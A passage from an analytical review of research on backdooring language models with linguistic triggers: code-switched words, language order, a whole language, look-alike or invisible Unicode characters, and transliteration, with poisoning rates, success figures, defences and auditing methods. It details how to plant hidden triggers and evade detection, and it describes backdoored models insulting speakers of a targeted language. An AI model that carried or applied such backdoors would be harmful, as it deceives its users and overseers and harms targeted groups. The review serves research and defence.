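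Qwen, the smallest of the three, was the easiest to poison with film reviews and the hardest to poison with questions. This reveals little about the effect of model size, because the models also come from different companies and had different training data. None has more than eight billion parameters, so the results are only weak evidence about the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

### Whether the switches pass as natural

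Lackner says the attack leaves the grammar and meaning of the text intact. Some of the examples are plausible, such as "Was ist die average elevation", where the switch comes between an article and the rest of its noun phrase, close to where Poplack's speakers switched most often. In others, counting three words puts the switch in an awkward place. The example review becomes "aber eine Sache's for sure", with the English "'s" attached to a German noun, which a bilingual reader would probably notice. Since "'s" cannot stand alone, this comes close to breaking Poplack's rule against switching between a word and its ending.

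The noun phrase pattern follows grammatical units more closely because it always switches a complete phrase, but it was less effective, most clearly on Llama. The attacker may therefore have to choose between a rule the model learns easily and one that produces better sentences.

Machine translation adds errors of its own, and Lackner acknowledges that it was "not entirely reliable" for making the switches. Yang and Chai, whose *CodeMixBench* tests how well models handle mixed language, also describe current techniques for generating such text as underdeveloped. Poor translation doesn't seem to prevent the attack from working, though. When Lackner replaced GPT-5.2 with an open translation model, the three-word trigger still succeeded 97.2% of the time on Qwen, 98.6% on Gemma and 91.8% on Llama. A clumsy switch into German is still recognisable as German, so high success rates are no evidence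 that the sentences look natural, and Lackner did not ask bilingual readers to judge them.

### The missing test on bilingual writing

Lackner measured clean performance only on unswitched examples, so the film reviews, all in English, could not reveal false activations. The question-answering test is more informative because it probably includes questions entirely in German. But neither test contains sentences in which a bilingual person mixed languages, and the rate of false activation on such writing is still unknown.

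Jin and colleagues' study probably has the same gap. Lackner describes all three of their datasets as English-only and mentions no test on natural Hindi–English text.

Users' habits could make even the three-word pattern common, as with English messages that open with "Hola". A German speaker might regularly type "Bitte korrigiere das" ("please correct this") above an English email. Whether this would trigger a backdoored model depends on what the model learned, which can't be determined from the published success rates. Zheng and colleagues advise against using a simple mixture of Chinese and English for their own trigger, because clean data could activate the backdoor.

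An auditor could narrow down the rule a model has learned by testing inputs that almost match the trigger. For the model trained to respond to three German words at the start of a review, the auditor could try two or ten German words at the start, or three at the end. A review entirely in German would show whether the switch matters, and one that begins in Dutch or French would show whether the words have to be German. Lackner's finished models would have suited all of these tests, since each had learned one known pattern.

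Testing near misses doesn't show how often real users would activate the backdoor by accident. To measure that, the auditor has to run both the suspect model and an unpoisoned one on text written by bilinguals. Only the suspect model's additional errors in the attacker's chosen direction would count as false activations. Suitable English–German text is hard to find because, as Lackner notes, the few code-switching datasets mostly pair English with Hindi or Spanish. This is less of an obstacle to testing Jin and colleagues' attack, since large annotated collections of Hindi–English writing already exist.

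## A language, or an order of languages, as the trigger

The switches that Lackner tested mostly cover a few words and leave the rest of the text in its usual language. Two other attacks use larger triggers. CL-Attack, which Zheng and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, divides a text among several languages and uses their order as the trigger. In *BadLingual*, the trigger is one whole language, so anyone who writes in it activates the backdoor.

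### Three languages in a fixed order

For CL-Attack, the attacker chooses a sequence of languages, divides the text into the same number of segments and puts each segment into the language for its position. With three segments $s_1, s_2, s_3$ and three languages $a, b, c$, the trigger function is

$$\tau(x) = T_a(s_1)\,T_b(s_2)\,T_c(s_3)$$

where $T_a$ means translation into language $a$. The order in the main experiments is Chinese, English, German. The review "The actors try hard, but the script is dull and the ending makes no sense" could become "演员们很努力，but the script is dull, und das Ende ergibt keinen Sinn". The function doesn't depend on what the text says, so it works on any text that is long enough to divide.

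Zheng and colleagues used 4,000 training examples and a poisoning rate of 5%, as Lackner did later. They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2 7B and Qwen 2 1.5B on two classification tasks and one question-answering task. The attack success rate was between 91% and 100%. On most tasks, clean performance stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model.

The smallest model learned this trigger easily, whereas the Qwen model of similar size in Lackner's thesis mostly failed to learn three German words at the start of a question as a trigger. Lackner takes CL-Attack's results as evidence that larger triggers are more reliable. Trigger size can't be the whole explanation, since translating the first sentence of a passage worked badly in the thesis. CL-Attack may work better because its trigger takes up the entire text, so the model doesn't have to find one change of language in a long input.

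Lackner also warns against comparing the two sets of results directly, because the model versions and data samples differ and CL-Attack's test set was smaller. Even a perfect score is imprecise on a small test set. If 100 out of 100 triggered inputs succeed, the true success rate could still plausibly be 97%.

### What the model had learned

A model could reach a high success rate without learning the order of the languages, by responding to a few German words that recur in the translations or to any text that contains both Chinese and German. Zheng and colleagues tested for this. When they retranslated the text, which changes the wording but keeps the languages in place, the success rate stayed at 100%. When they replaced one of the languages or changed the order, it fell to 0%. The backdoor therefore depended on the sequence of languages and not on particular words. No published test of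 switches inside a sentence gives such direct evidence of a pattern trigger.

A trigger this exact is also fragile. Li and colleagues point out in their survey that the attack fails once something disrupts the combination of languages. A website that automatically translates every post into English would disrupt it even if no one suspected a backdoor. The defence that Zheng and colleagues propose relies on the same effect.

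Requiring an exact order should also keep false activations low, since most people who mix languages use two, and few would use these three in this order. But some users might do it regularly. A Chinese student in Germany could ask a question in Chinese, paste a paragraph from an English article and add the German wording of the assignment. This prompt would match the trigger if the model treats it all as one text.

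### Whether three-language text looks ordinary

Zheng and colleagues argue that CL-Attack is stealthier than earlier triggers, based partly on the perplexity of the poisoned text and its similarity in meaning to the original. They translated the non-English parts into English before calculating these scores. This is reasonable for similarity, because a comparison of meaning shouldn't depend on the language, but for perplexity it removes the switching between languages, which is the feature that most needs testing. The film review above would become something like "The actors work hard, but the script is dull, and the ending makes no sense", which would have low perplexity under any English model. A low score therefore shows that the translations are fluent, but not whether the untranslated text would also score low under a filter that handles all three languages.

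A better test would give the unaltered text to a multilingual model. Perplexity would probably rise sharply for the first word or two after each switch and then fall, since several German words make further German predictable, so the average for the whole text might be moderate. A filter that removes one word at a time would also achieve little, because the rest of the German segment would remain.

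Human readers are harder to fool. CL-Attack was inspired by the cross-lingual prompts that people write, such as an instruction in one language about a text in another, but even text in two languages is uncommon. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), bilingual data made up 2% of a training corpus of 240 billion tokens. About 72% of that was code-switching, largely from forums, shopping sites and social media, so code-switched text was roughly 1.4% of the whole corpus. Text that moves through three languages in a set order must be much rarer, especially in something as short as a one-sentence film review.

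This oddness matters most if someone inspects the training data. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a person who reads 50 randomly chosen examples has a good chance of seeing at least one poisoned example:

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

The chance is the same for Lackner's triggers, but a reader could attribute one German word in an English review to a bilingual writer's habit. A review in Chinese, English and German would stand out, especially in an otherwise English dataset. An attacker who publishes a finished model and keeps the training data private avoids this kind of inspection.

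### One language as the trigger

*BadLingual* assumes the attacker is a malicious provider who trains a model and then releases it or runs it as an online service. The paper tests two harmful outputs. One is an insulting statement, in the user's language, that its speakers are less intelligent. The other is a fixed wrong answer, such as option A on every multiple-choice question.

In the first of the paper's two settings, the attacker knows what task the model will perform. The attacker machine-translates 5% of the training examples into the trigger language and replaces their outputs. The paper tested seven trigger languages, including German, Arabic and Korean, on film reviews and news articles. The attack succeeded between 96.2% and 99.9% of the time on both mBERT, an older multilingual model from Google, and Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on English text stayed within about one percentage point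 of that of the unpoisoned models. A whole language should be an easy trigger to learn, because nearly every word in the text identifies it.

The results varied more when the models had to write an answer. With German as the trigger, Llama 3.1 8B produced the insult on 98.8% of commonsense questions and the wrong answer on 94.3%. *BadLingual* summarises these results as a success rate above 90%, but GLM-4 9B, a Chinese model, reached only 25.5% to 62.9% on school science questions, depending on the language and the output.

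The wrong-answer figures also lack a baseline. One of the datasets has three options per question, so option A should be correct about a third of the time, and an unpoisoned model would often choose it correctly. The insult doesn't have this problem, because an unpoisoned model would hardly ever produce it in reply to a question about everyday life.

### How precise the targeting is

Unlike Lackner's thesis, *BadLingual* reports how often the backdoor fired on clean inputs. The rate was zero or close to it in most settings. The clearest exception was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with German as the trigger, where the rate was 40.5% for the insult on commonsense questions. That is hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy on clean questions, which fell only from 59.2% to 54.6%. A larger drop would be expected if the model had answered two in five of them with an insult. The paper's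 formula for false activations compares the languages of the outputs, so the rate may include harmless answers in the wrong language.

A bigger problem is that the clean test inputs were all in English. The training data for these attacks consisted of clean English examples and poisoned examples in the trigger language, so a model could fit it by treating any language other than English as the trigger. The paper's opening illustration shows French and Chinese users getting normal answers from a model with a German trigger, but the accuracy tests don't check this. A few hundred questions in Dutch or French would have shown whether the backdoor responds to German in particular.

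The triggered test inputs are machine translations of complete texts, so they provide little evidence of how the model would respond to a bilingual user who mixes languages in one prompt, such as "Kannst du this paragraph kürzer machen?" ("Can you make this paragraph shorter?"). The backdoor might require a certain proportion of German, or a single German word might be enough. If one word is enough, people who mix German with another language would activate the backdoor almost as often as people who write only in German.

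### From one task to any task

The simple version of the attack works poorly on tasks other than the one used for poisoning, which matters because people ask chatbots about many things. *BadLingual* poisoned a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on commonsense questions, with German as the trigger, and then tested the backdoor on other tasks. The success rate was 97.8% on commonsense questions, 49.7% on school mathematics, 17.0% on questions about social situations and 6.4% on yes-or-no questions. The model had apparently learned to respond to German questions of one particular kind.

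In the paper's second setting, the attacker doesn't know what users will ask. The attacker first trains the model on 100 everyday sentences in the trigger language, each paired with the insult. A program then searches for opening words that make the backdoored model behave normally, penalising high perplexity so that the openings remain recognisable as German or French. The attacker trains the model further on these openings, again paired with the insult, to try to close the gaps in what it treats as the trigger.

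The table gives the average success rate over six tasks, first for training without the search and then for training with it.

| Chat model | German | Italian | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4% → 55.8% | 29.1% → 23.0% | 40.5% → 77.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57.0% → 67.8% | 43.2% → 54.2% | 66.8% → 88.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.0% → 16.0% | 13.8% → 38.4% | 16.7% → 24.8% |

The paper emphasises the largest gain, 37 percentage points for French on Llama. Across all nine combinations, the average rose by 12 points, from 37.6% to 49.6%, and two combinations got worse. The paper suggests that its settings didn't suit every language equally well. Qwen often replied in Chinese to questions in other languages, which the paper attributes to the large share of Chinese in Qwen's training data. Average accuracy on English questions fell by at most 2.7 points compared with the original chat models.

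A language trigger that applies to every task is therefore much less dependable than CL-Attack was on the tasks it was trained for. But an attacker who wants to insult German speakers doesn't need a success rate near 100%. If the model answers half of their questions with an insult, most of these users will see one within a few minutes.

### Harm aimed at speakers of one language

*BadLingual* warns that a backdoor aimed at the speakers of one language could inflame conflicts between ethnic or regional groups. But language is only an approximate way to select people. A French trigger would affect users in Senegal and Quebec as well as in France, and it would miss French people who write to chatbots in English. According to the paper, English is a poor choice for a targeted attack because more than a billion people speak it as a second language. A Japanese trigger would be more selective because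 most Japanese speakers live in one country.

Some languages may also be harder to use as triggers. *BadLingual* tested twelve on Llama 3.1 8B, and most reached a success rate of about 90%, but Thai and Mongolian did not. The paper attributes this to the model's poor vocabulary coverage of the two languages. If that is right, better support for them would make them more effective triggers and remove the protection their speakers now have. Li and colleagues note that the attack still needs testing on dialects and on languages with little training data.

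The paper's estimate that the attack could affect about 1.04 billion people is not convincing. It multiplies the world's 1.14 billion Chinese speakers by the attack's 91.34% success rate, but that rate is a share of prompts, not people. If a model misbehaved on 91% of Chinese prompts, over 99% of the people who sent it two such prompts would encounter the backdoor. The number of victims would depend mainly on how many Chinese speakers used that model, which would be far fewer than a billion.

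Harm subtler than an insult would be hard to trace to a backdoor, because unpoisoned models already treat some groups of speakers worse than others. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found significant stereotyping in the traits models linked to dialect speakers and in the decisions models made about them. A backdoor that rated one group's job applications slightly lower could pass for this kind of bias. Wrong answers in a smaller language could similarly look like the weak performance its users are accustomed to.

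An investigator trying to tell planted harm from ordinary bias would want to compare the model with an unpoisoned version, which a dishonest provider has no reason to supply. *BadLingual* tested only fixed outputs, so it is unknown whether a language trigger could reliably produce such a subtle change.

### Who activates the trigger, and how soon people notice

Backdoors can escape routine evaluation because only someone who knows the trigger will send the right input, as *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains. CL-Attack's backdoor could stay hidden for years because other users are unlikely to produce the same sequence of languages by accident. The attacker has to write the triggered text or get someone else to submit it, so the backdoor is useful when a model judges the attacker's own text, for instance in a filter that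 decides which posts to remove.

With a backdoor like the one in *BadLingual*, every speaker of the chosen language can activate it, which also means that every speaker can discover it. At a success rate of 98.8%, one German question would almost certainly be enough. The less dependable version takes slightly longer to find. On Llama, its average rate for German was 55.8%, so if each prompt is independent of the others, the chance that five German prompts all get normal answers is

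$$(1 - 0.558)^5 \approx 0.017$$

or 1.7%. On Qwen, where the average rate was 16.0%, the chance is about 42%. A weaker attack is therefore more likely to pass a brief check, but it would still come to light quickly in a product with thousands of German-speaking users, provided that their complaints reached someone who could read them.

Testing only in English would miss the backdoor, however many prompts the testers used. The developer might then learn of it only after the intended victims had been using the model.

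For an auditor, CL-Attack is harder to find by chance but easier to search for than its obscurity suggests. If a model supports ten languages, there are

$$10 \times 9 \times 8 = 720$$

ways to put three different ones in order. Because the wording made no difference in the control test, one or two texts in each order might be enough to expose the backdoor. With 100 languages, the number of orders rises to 970,200, and an attacker could also use four segments or return to an earlier language.

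## Transliteration, mixed scripts and look-alike characters

The triggers described so far change the language of a text. An attacker could instead keep the language and change the characters that spell it. One way is transliteration, as when Hindi speakers type "bahut" in ordinary Latin letters for "बहुत" ("very"). Many Arabic speakers also transliterate, using digits for sounds that Latin letters lack, as in "7abibi" ("my dear"). Openly mixed text, such as "बहुत funny", visibly combines two scripts. Disguised text appears to use one script but contains look-alike characters from another, such as a Cyrillic "а" in an English word, or invisible characters.

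Millions of people routinely transliterate or openly mix scripts. Look-alike characters also appear by accident, because the Cyrillic "с" and the Latin "c" share a key on Russian keyboards, but they are rare in English text. Nearly all the published experiments test look-alike characters, so they provide little evidence about transliteration and open mixing.

### One word in four versions

Computers store each character as a number defined by Unicode, a standard that covers nearly all writing systems. UTF-8, the usual format for saving these numbers, takes one byte for a basic Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for a Devanagari character. A tokenizer then cuts the encoded text into tokens, which become the model's input.

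*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 tokenizers. The smallest vocabulary, with 259 entries, belongs to ByT5, a Google model that treats each byte as a token, so its token counts are easy to work out by hand.

| What the writer types | Characters | ByT5 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| बहुत | 4 | 12 |
| bahut | 5 | 5 |
| bohot, another common spelling | 5 | 5 |
| bаhut, with a Cyrillic "а" | 5 | 6 |

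The Devanagari version of the word shares no tokens with the Latin ones. The two Latin spellings differ in two of five tokens. The last version looks identical to "bahut" on most screens, but it has the bytes 208 and 176 where "bahut" has the single byte 97.

Most models use a vocabulary of common words and fragments, called tokens, chosen mainly by how often they occur in a sample of text. A frequent English word is usually one token, but a romanised Hindi word may break into several, and two spellings of it may break in different places.

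Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, show how look-alike characters can hide a word from BERT. Their example is an abusive comment whose last word BERT's tokenizer normally splits into two tokens. When they replaced three of that word's letters with look-alikes, the tokenizer could no longer match any part of it and used the single token that stands for anything unknown. The model no longer received the insult, although a reader could still see it.

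The model uses each token's number to look up a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token, and never receives the shapes of the letters. It can learn that "बहुत" and "bahut" mean the same thing only from texts that use them in similar ways. Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues, in *Neither Here Nor There*, found that multilingual models often don't learn such links well. They compared how several models represent the same sentences in English, Devanagari Hindi and romanised Hindi-English. Standard models aligned the English and Hindi versions well but connected the mixed version only loosely to either. Further training on mixed text brought it closer to English but weakened the link between English and Hindi.

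This suggests that a backdoor could learn to distinguish romanised text from both languages. But the romanised sentences also mixed languages, so the script may only partly explain the loose connection.

### Look-alike letters in text models

Li and colleagues took their look-alikes from a list that the Unicode Consortium publishes to help people detect this kind of deception. For "e", the list includes the Cyrillic "е" and the "℮" that marks estimated quantities on packaging. The attacker in their experiments controls less than 3% of the training data and doesn't know the model's architecture.

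In the first experiment, they fine-tuned BERT to recognise toxic comments. They replaced one to five characters at the front, middle or end of some toxic comments and labelled these comments harmless. At a poisoning rate of 3%, replacing one character gave success rates between 68.64% and 85.59%, depending on its position, and replacing three gave between 94.03% and 98.65%. With three characters replaced at the front, 87 poisoned comments, or 0.3% of the training set, were enough for a 97.91% success rate. The model's score on ordinary comments hardly changed.

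Lackner's three-word trigger already worked most of the time with 100 poisoned reviews. Those 87 comments are close to that number but make up a much smaller share of the training data. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

The look-alike trigger should be easy for BERT to learn because, whichever look-alike characters the attacker uses, BERT receives the same unknown token whenever the tokenizer fails to recognise the word. In effect, BERT learns a fixed-token trigger. Anything else that the tokenizer cannot represent, such as a rare emoji, would also produce this token and could set off the backdoor by accident. This would show up in the score on ordinary comments only if enough of them had such characters in the right place.

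The success rates also lack a baseline. Replacing the letters of an insult hides it from an unpoisoned filter too, so some of the altered comments might have passed as harmless without a backdoor.

A second experiment avoids this problem because an unpoisoned model would almost never produce the attacker's output. Li and colleagues replaced the first three letters of English sentences and trained a translation model to add a French sentence about election information on "our website". The attack succeeded on close to 100% of 1,000 test sentences, even at a poisoning rate of 0.05%. At that rate, an attacker would still have to alter about 20,000 of the 40.8 million sentence pairs in the training set.

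The translation model responded mostly to triggers at the start. Three replaced characters worked 99.8% of the time at the start, 35.6% at random positions and 5.7% at the end. In a third experiment, on question answering, a backdoor trained with the trigger in one position could also fire with it in another. Because these results differ, an auditor can't assume that testing look-alikes in one position will expose a trigger in another.

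The question-answering attack needed only 27 poisoned examples out of about 92,000 to succeed 91% of the time. But the attacker also had to insert the desired answer into the passage that accompanied each question, so someone who could alter only the question could not produce that answer.

### Characters with no width

Chen and colleagues went further and used characters that readers cannot see. Their attack can use 24 zero-width Unicode characters and 31 control characters from early computing. Inserting one of the zero-width characters into a word turned the whole word into the unknown token, as look-alikes did in BERT.

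With the altered word at the end of the text, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of IMDb film reviews, 99.3% of Amazon reviews and 100% of the sentences in a third dataset, made up of film reviews labelled with five classes. Accuracy on clean text fell by 0.1 percentage points on the first two datasets and rose by 1.5 on the third. The IMDb and Amazon models were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in sequence, and the attack's success on them depended on the altered word's position. On IMDb, with 10% of the training data poisoned, changing a single character worked every time at the end of a review but only 71.8% of the time in the middle.

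Chen and colleagues also used software to score how similar in meaning the altered texts were to the originals. Their character-level triggers scored lowest, below triggers that replaced a whole word or changed a sentence. The researchers suggest that the scoring model had no useful representation of the altered words. A low score can therefore mean that the software failed to process the text correctly, even when a reader would see no change.

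### One Cyrillic letter in an image generator

In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) planted look-alike triggers in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They changed only its text encoder, which turns a prompt into vectors. When a prompt for boats on a lake had a Cyrillic "о" in place of a Latin one, the system produced pictures of the singer Rick Astley.

The attacker in this scenario trains the encoder and publishes it for others to download. Training starts with two copies of the original encoder. One copy, $E$, stays fixed, and the attacker adjusts the other, $\tilde{E}$, to minimise

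$$L = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w \in X'} d\big(E(w), \tilde{E}(w)\big) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v \in X} d\big(E(y_t), \tilde{E}(v \oplus t)\big)$$

Here $X'$ and $X$ are two batches of prompts, and $d$ measures how far apart two encodings are. The first term keeps ordinary prompts close to their original encodings. The second moves the encoding of every prompt with the trigger character, $v \oplus t$, towards the encoding of the attacker's description, $y_t$. The weight $\beta$ was 0.1. Planting one backdoor took less than two minutes.

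Struppek and colleagues report no attack success rate, because an image can match a description more or less closely. They instead measured how close the match was, and it remained good with 32 backdoors in one encoder, each triggered by a different character. In some cases, though, parts of the original prompt still appeared in the image, or the attacker had to replace more than one letter.

The 32 backdoors show that look-alike triggers don't depend on the unknown token. If the encoder had received the same token for all 32 characters, it could not have distinguished the backdoors. The attack is therefore more relevant to current language models than the experiments on BERT are, although the attacker needs much more control.

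A trigger as precise as a single Cyrillic "о" can still fire by accident. The letter is out of place in the English word "boat" but is one of the most common letters in Russian. Struppek and colleagues used English captions to check that the encoder still handled clean prompts normally, so it is unknown whether a Russian prompt would also have triggered the backdoor.

### What newer tokenizers change

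There appears to be no recent study of look-alike triggers in today's large chat models. Tokenization has changed, however. Altıntaş and colleagues explain that some tokenizers can fall back on single bytes for characters outside their vocabulary, so they don't need an unknown token. With such a tokenizer, a Cyrillic "а" and a rare emoji produce different tokens, and a backdoor that responds to one need not respond to the other. The attacker gets fewer false activations but can no longer swap one look-alike for another and expect the same result.

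To isolate the effect of the tokenizer, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about one billion parameters each, with the same architecture, starting weights and mix of training data. The main test uses 40 easy questions in five languages, which native speakers altered by hand. Some versions have Cyrillic letters in Latin-script words. Others imitate Turkish typed on an English keyboard, where "ş" becomes "s", or write Chinese in Pinyin, its standard romanisation.

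Two unusual tokenizers, ByT5's and TokenMonster, handled the changes substantially better than the standard types. Noisy text did more damage in other languages than in English, and every tokenizer handled decorative characters, such as circled letters, poorly.

None of these models had a backdoor, and good results on altered text would not show that a model is safe from one. A model that reads every byte can recognize a word despite a Cyrillic letter and still learn to treat that letter as a trigger. Researchers would need to run a poisoning experiment on the same 14 models to find out which tokenizers make look-alike triggers harder to plant.

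### What Unicode checks catch

Software can remove many disguised characters before a model receives the text. Unicode normalisation converts different encodings of the same character into one. Its basic form gives "é" the same encoding whether it was stored as one character or as an "e" plus an accent. A stronger form, compatibility normalisation, also replaces decorative variants with the plain letter. Software can also flag words that contain letters from more than one script.

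| Text | Compatibility normalisation | Check for two scripts in one word |
|---|---|---|
| "bahut" with a mathematical italic "a" | Restores the plain letter | No warning |
| "bahut" with a Cyrillic "а" | No change | Warning |
| "bahut" with a zero-width character | No change | No warning |
| "बहुत funny" | No change | No warning |
| "bahut" or "bohot" | No change | No warning |

Normalisation would have undone one of the examples that Li and colleagues give from their translation experiment. The first three letters of "Unfortunately" in that example are a mathematical bold italic "U", a Gothic "n" and a typewriter-style "f", which Unicode defines as variants of the ordinary letters. Normalisation does not change the Cyrillic "а", because Unicode defines it as a separate letter. A defender can instead use the Unicode Consortium's list of look-alike characters to replace each character with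 the one it resembles.

The script check flags some harmless words and misses some disguised ones. Russian writers sometimes add a Cyrillic ending to a brand name in Latin letters, as in "iPhone-ом", which the check would flag. It would miss a word written entirely in look-alike letters, such as the Cyrillic "сор", which looks like the English "cop". But "сор" is also the Russian for "litter", and only the surrounding text can show which word the writer meant.

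Zero-width characters need a separate rule, and deleting all of them would damage legitimate text. Persian writers use one inside common words to keep two letters from joining, and another joins several symbols into one emoji. Struppek and colleagues suggest scanning prompts for non-Latin characters. This causes few false alarms if everyone writes in English, but in a multilingual product it would flag every prompt in Russian, Greek or Hindi.

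These checks can therefore make disguised triggers much less useful if the developer applies them to both the training data and users' prompts. Cleaning only the training data prevents the model from learning the trigger from that data, but a downloaded model may already contain a backdoor.

Romanised Hindi passes every check because nothing in it is disguised. The "a" in "bahut" really is a Latin "a". A spelling checker, which Li and colleagues consider a simple defence against look-alikes, would have the opposite problem. An English one would reject nearly every Hindi word, and a Hindi one would need a standard romanised spelling, which doesn't exist. If four of the words in "Mujhe yeh film bahut pasand aayi" have two common spellings each, the sentence can appear in

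$$2^4 = 16$$

versions, all of them normal.

Converting romanised words back into Devanagari would remove this variation, but the software first has to recognise which words are Hindi. In Latin letters, the Hindi for "I" is often "main" and the Hindi for "were" is "the". The model receives the same characters as it would for the English words, and only context distinguishes the meanings.

### Transliterated text as a trigger

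No published study appears to have tested transliteration itself as a backdoor trigger. Jin and colleagues' attack, which put Hindi items into English texts, may have used it, but Lackner, who summarises the attack, doesn't say whether the Hindi was in Devanagari or Latin letters. Some of their switches occur inside a word, which would look more natural in Latin letters. Even if the Hindi was romanised, results with their fixed list would not show that a model can learn romanisation as a general pattern.

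The nearest clear evidence is for the other direction, from Latin letters into Devanagari. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* (Beniwal, Panda and Singh, 2025) mainly studies whether a backdoor planted in one language also works in others. Its triggers for a toxicity classifier included "cf" and a Devanagari version that spells out the names of the two letters. The two triggers' success rates differed by less than 1%, which suggests that a model can learn a fixed trigger about equally well in either script. But both triggers were fixed strings, and "cf" has no meaning. The experiment didn't test the common practice of writing a whole language in another script.

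A romanisation trigger would probably work, because models easily learn to respond to a whole language. It would also fire constantly if it responded to any Hindi in Latin letters. *"Hinglish" Language* (Gupta, 2019) reports that more than 350 million people speak Hinglish, a blend of Hindi and English. That figure doesn't show how many of them type Hindi in Latin letters, but Gupta built a classifier for abusive Hinglish posts, and a backdoor in such a system could affect many ordinary users.

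An attacker who wants to harm these users would want the backdoor to activate often, as with the language triggers in *BadLingual*. Testing in Hindi might not reveal the backdoor if the testers used only Devanagari. The model would behave normally for them, while people who typed the same questions in Latin letters would get the attacker's output.

A trigger tied to one spelling, such as "bohot", would fire less often. It would also be an ordinary fixed-token trigger, and it would affect only people who spelled the word that way. An auditor who tested only "bahut" would miss it.

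An auditor could look for either kind by giving a suspect model the same Hindi sentences in Devanagari and in several romanised spellings. The collection that Sheth and colleagues annotated covers Hindi–English text in both scripts, so it could supply some of the material. Models often handle romanised text worse even without a backdoor, so the auditor again needs an unpoisoned model for comparison. If only the suspect model gives a particular wrong answer, and only when the input is in Latin letters, that would be strong evidence of an attack.

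## How implanted behaviour spreads from one language to others

Beniwal and colleagues tested their Devanagari trigger as part of a study of cross-lingual transfer, in which a backdoor planted with data in one language also works in languages whose data the attacker never touched. Published success rates in the untouched languages range from 0% to nearly 100%, and much of the difference seems to depend on which model is attacked.

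### Why a backdoor can cross languages

Implanted behaviour spreads most simply through shared tokens. The trigger "cf" is the same token in an English sentence and a Spanish one, so training on English examples that contain it can also affect the model's answers in Spanish. Brand names and numbers often stay the same across languages too.

A translated trigger has to work through its meaning instead. Each layer of a model updates the vectors that represent the text, and in the middle layers, sentences with the same meaning often have similar vectors whatever their language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) examined models trained on different mixtures of languages. The models used highly similar internal features for all their languages, and language-specific processing emerged only in the later layers, where the output words are determined.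 Models trained without any English had the same structure.

*Can you map it to English?* (2025) tested whether models use similar vectors across languages or only produce them as a by-product. For questions that models answered wrongly in languages other than English, replacing some of a model's internal activations with those from the English version could correct the answer. In certain middle layers, this worked only if the English sentence had the same meaning, which suggests that models rely on the shared representation.

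Neither route guarantees that a backdoor will spread. If all the poisoned examples are in French, the model could learn to refuse whenever the trigger is present, or only when the trigger is present and the text is French. Both rules fit the training data equally well, because no example contains the trigger in another language. The model may also learn something in between. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the backdoor fires when the score

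$$s = 6m + 3f$$

is above 5, where $m$ is how clearly the model recognises the trigger, from 0 to 1, and $f$ is 1 for French text and 0 for any other language. An ordinary French request scores 3 and gets a normal answer. With the trigger, it scores 9. A German request with a translated trigger scores 6 if the model recognises the trigger fully, but only 4.2 if $m$ is 0.7, and then nothing happens. A real model combines far more features, but a threshold like this would explain why many of the success rates below are close to either 0% or 100%.

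However, making the representations of two languages more alike doesn't always improve transfer between them. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) used extra training to do this in encoders, the type of model that includes BERT, but performance on tasks in other languages did not reliably improve.

### TuBA: poison in one or two languages

In *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) poisoned instruction data, the pairs of requests and answers that teach a model to act as an assistant. Their main experiments used BLOOM 7.1B, an open multilingual model, and 5,000 examples in each of 12 languages. The trigger was a harmless remark at the end of a request, "I like this topic." The attacker wanted the model to give a hateful reply, refuse with a plausible excuse, or mention Pan American Airways, a defunct airline. For the tests, the researchers translated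 the trigger into the language of each request.

They first altered 20% of the examples in a single language, or 1,000 of the 60,000 training examples (1.7%). In that language, the hateful reply appeared over 99% of the time. It spread to other languages mainly when the poisoned data was in Russian, Japanese, Vietnamese or Chinese. Poisoning the Chinese data, for example, made the reply appear over 50% of the time in English and Vietnamese.

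Poisoning two languages worked better than poisoning one. The table shows the success rates after He and colleagues altered 20% of the Spanish and 20% of the Indonesian examples.

| Language of the request | Hateful reply | Refusal in English | Refusal in the user's language | Airline mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0% | 99.8% | 88.8% | 99.8% |
| French | 98.7% | 99.2% | 65.5% | 99.8% |
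| Vietnamese | 99.8% | 99.2% | 88.7% | 99.2% |
| Russian | 46.8% | 82.3% | 32.0% | 2.0% |
| German | 0.0% | 60.2% | 21.5% | 1.7% |
| Japanese | 8.0% | 34.3% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Thai | 0.5% | 14.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Average of the ten unpoisoned languages | 53.9% | 69.7% | 49.0% | 50.2% |

The averages in the last row exclude Spanish and Indonesian, so they are lower than the paper's averages of 61.6% for the hateful reply and 74.7% for the refusal in English.

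He and colleagues attribute the weak results in German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai to the absence of these languages from BLOOM's pre-training data. This explanation fits the results better than language similarity does, since the backdoor spread to Vietnamese but hardly to German. The chosen behaviour also matters, because the German trigger never produced the hateful reply but produced an English refusal 60.2% of the time.

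The attack still worked with less poisoned data. When He and colleagues altered 5% of the examples in each of the two languages, which made up 0.8% of the whole training set, the average success rate across all 12 languages was above 65% for English refusals and above 40% for the hateful reply.

Leaving the trigger in English, whatever the language of the request, raised the average success rate above 95% for the hateful reply, the English refusal and the airline, about 35 percentage points higher than with translated triggers. A fixed English sentence gives the model the same tokens every time, so it doesn't need to recognise a translation. The English trigger was much worse at producing refusals in the user's own language. It produced them for only about 10% of the test requests, and most of the other refusals were in Spanish or Indonesian.

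Other open models gave very different results. The average success rate over 12 languages was 95% for three of the behaviours on Gemma 7B, but below 12% for the hateful reply and the English refusal on Llama 3 8B. Part of this gap came from the scoring, which did not count a bad reply as a success if it was in the user's language. Llama 3 often produced such replies. Its success rate rose considerably when He and colleagues counted them, but stayed below those of the other models.

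### What the 99% figure measures

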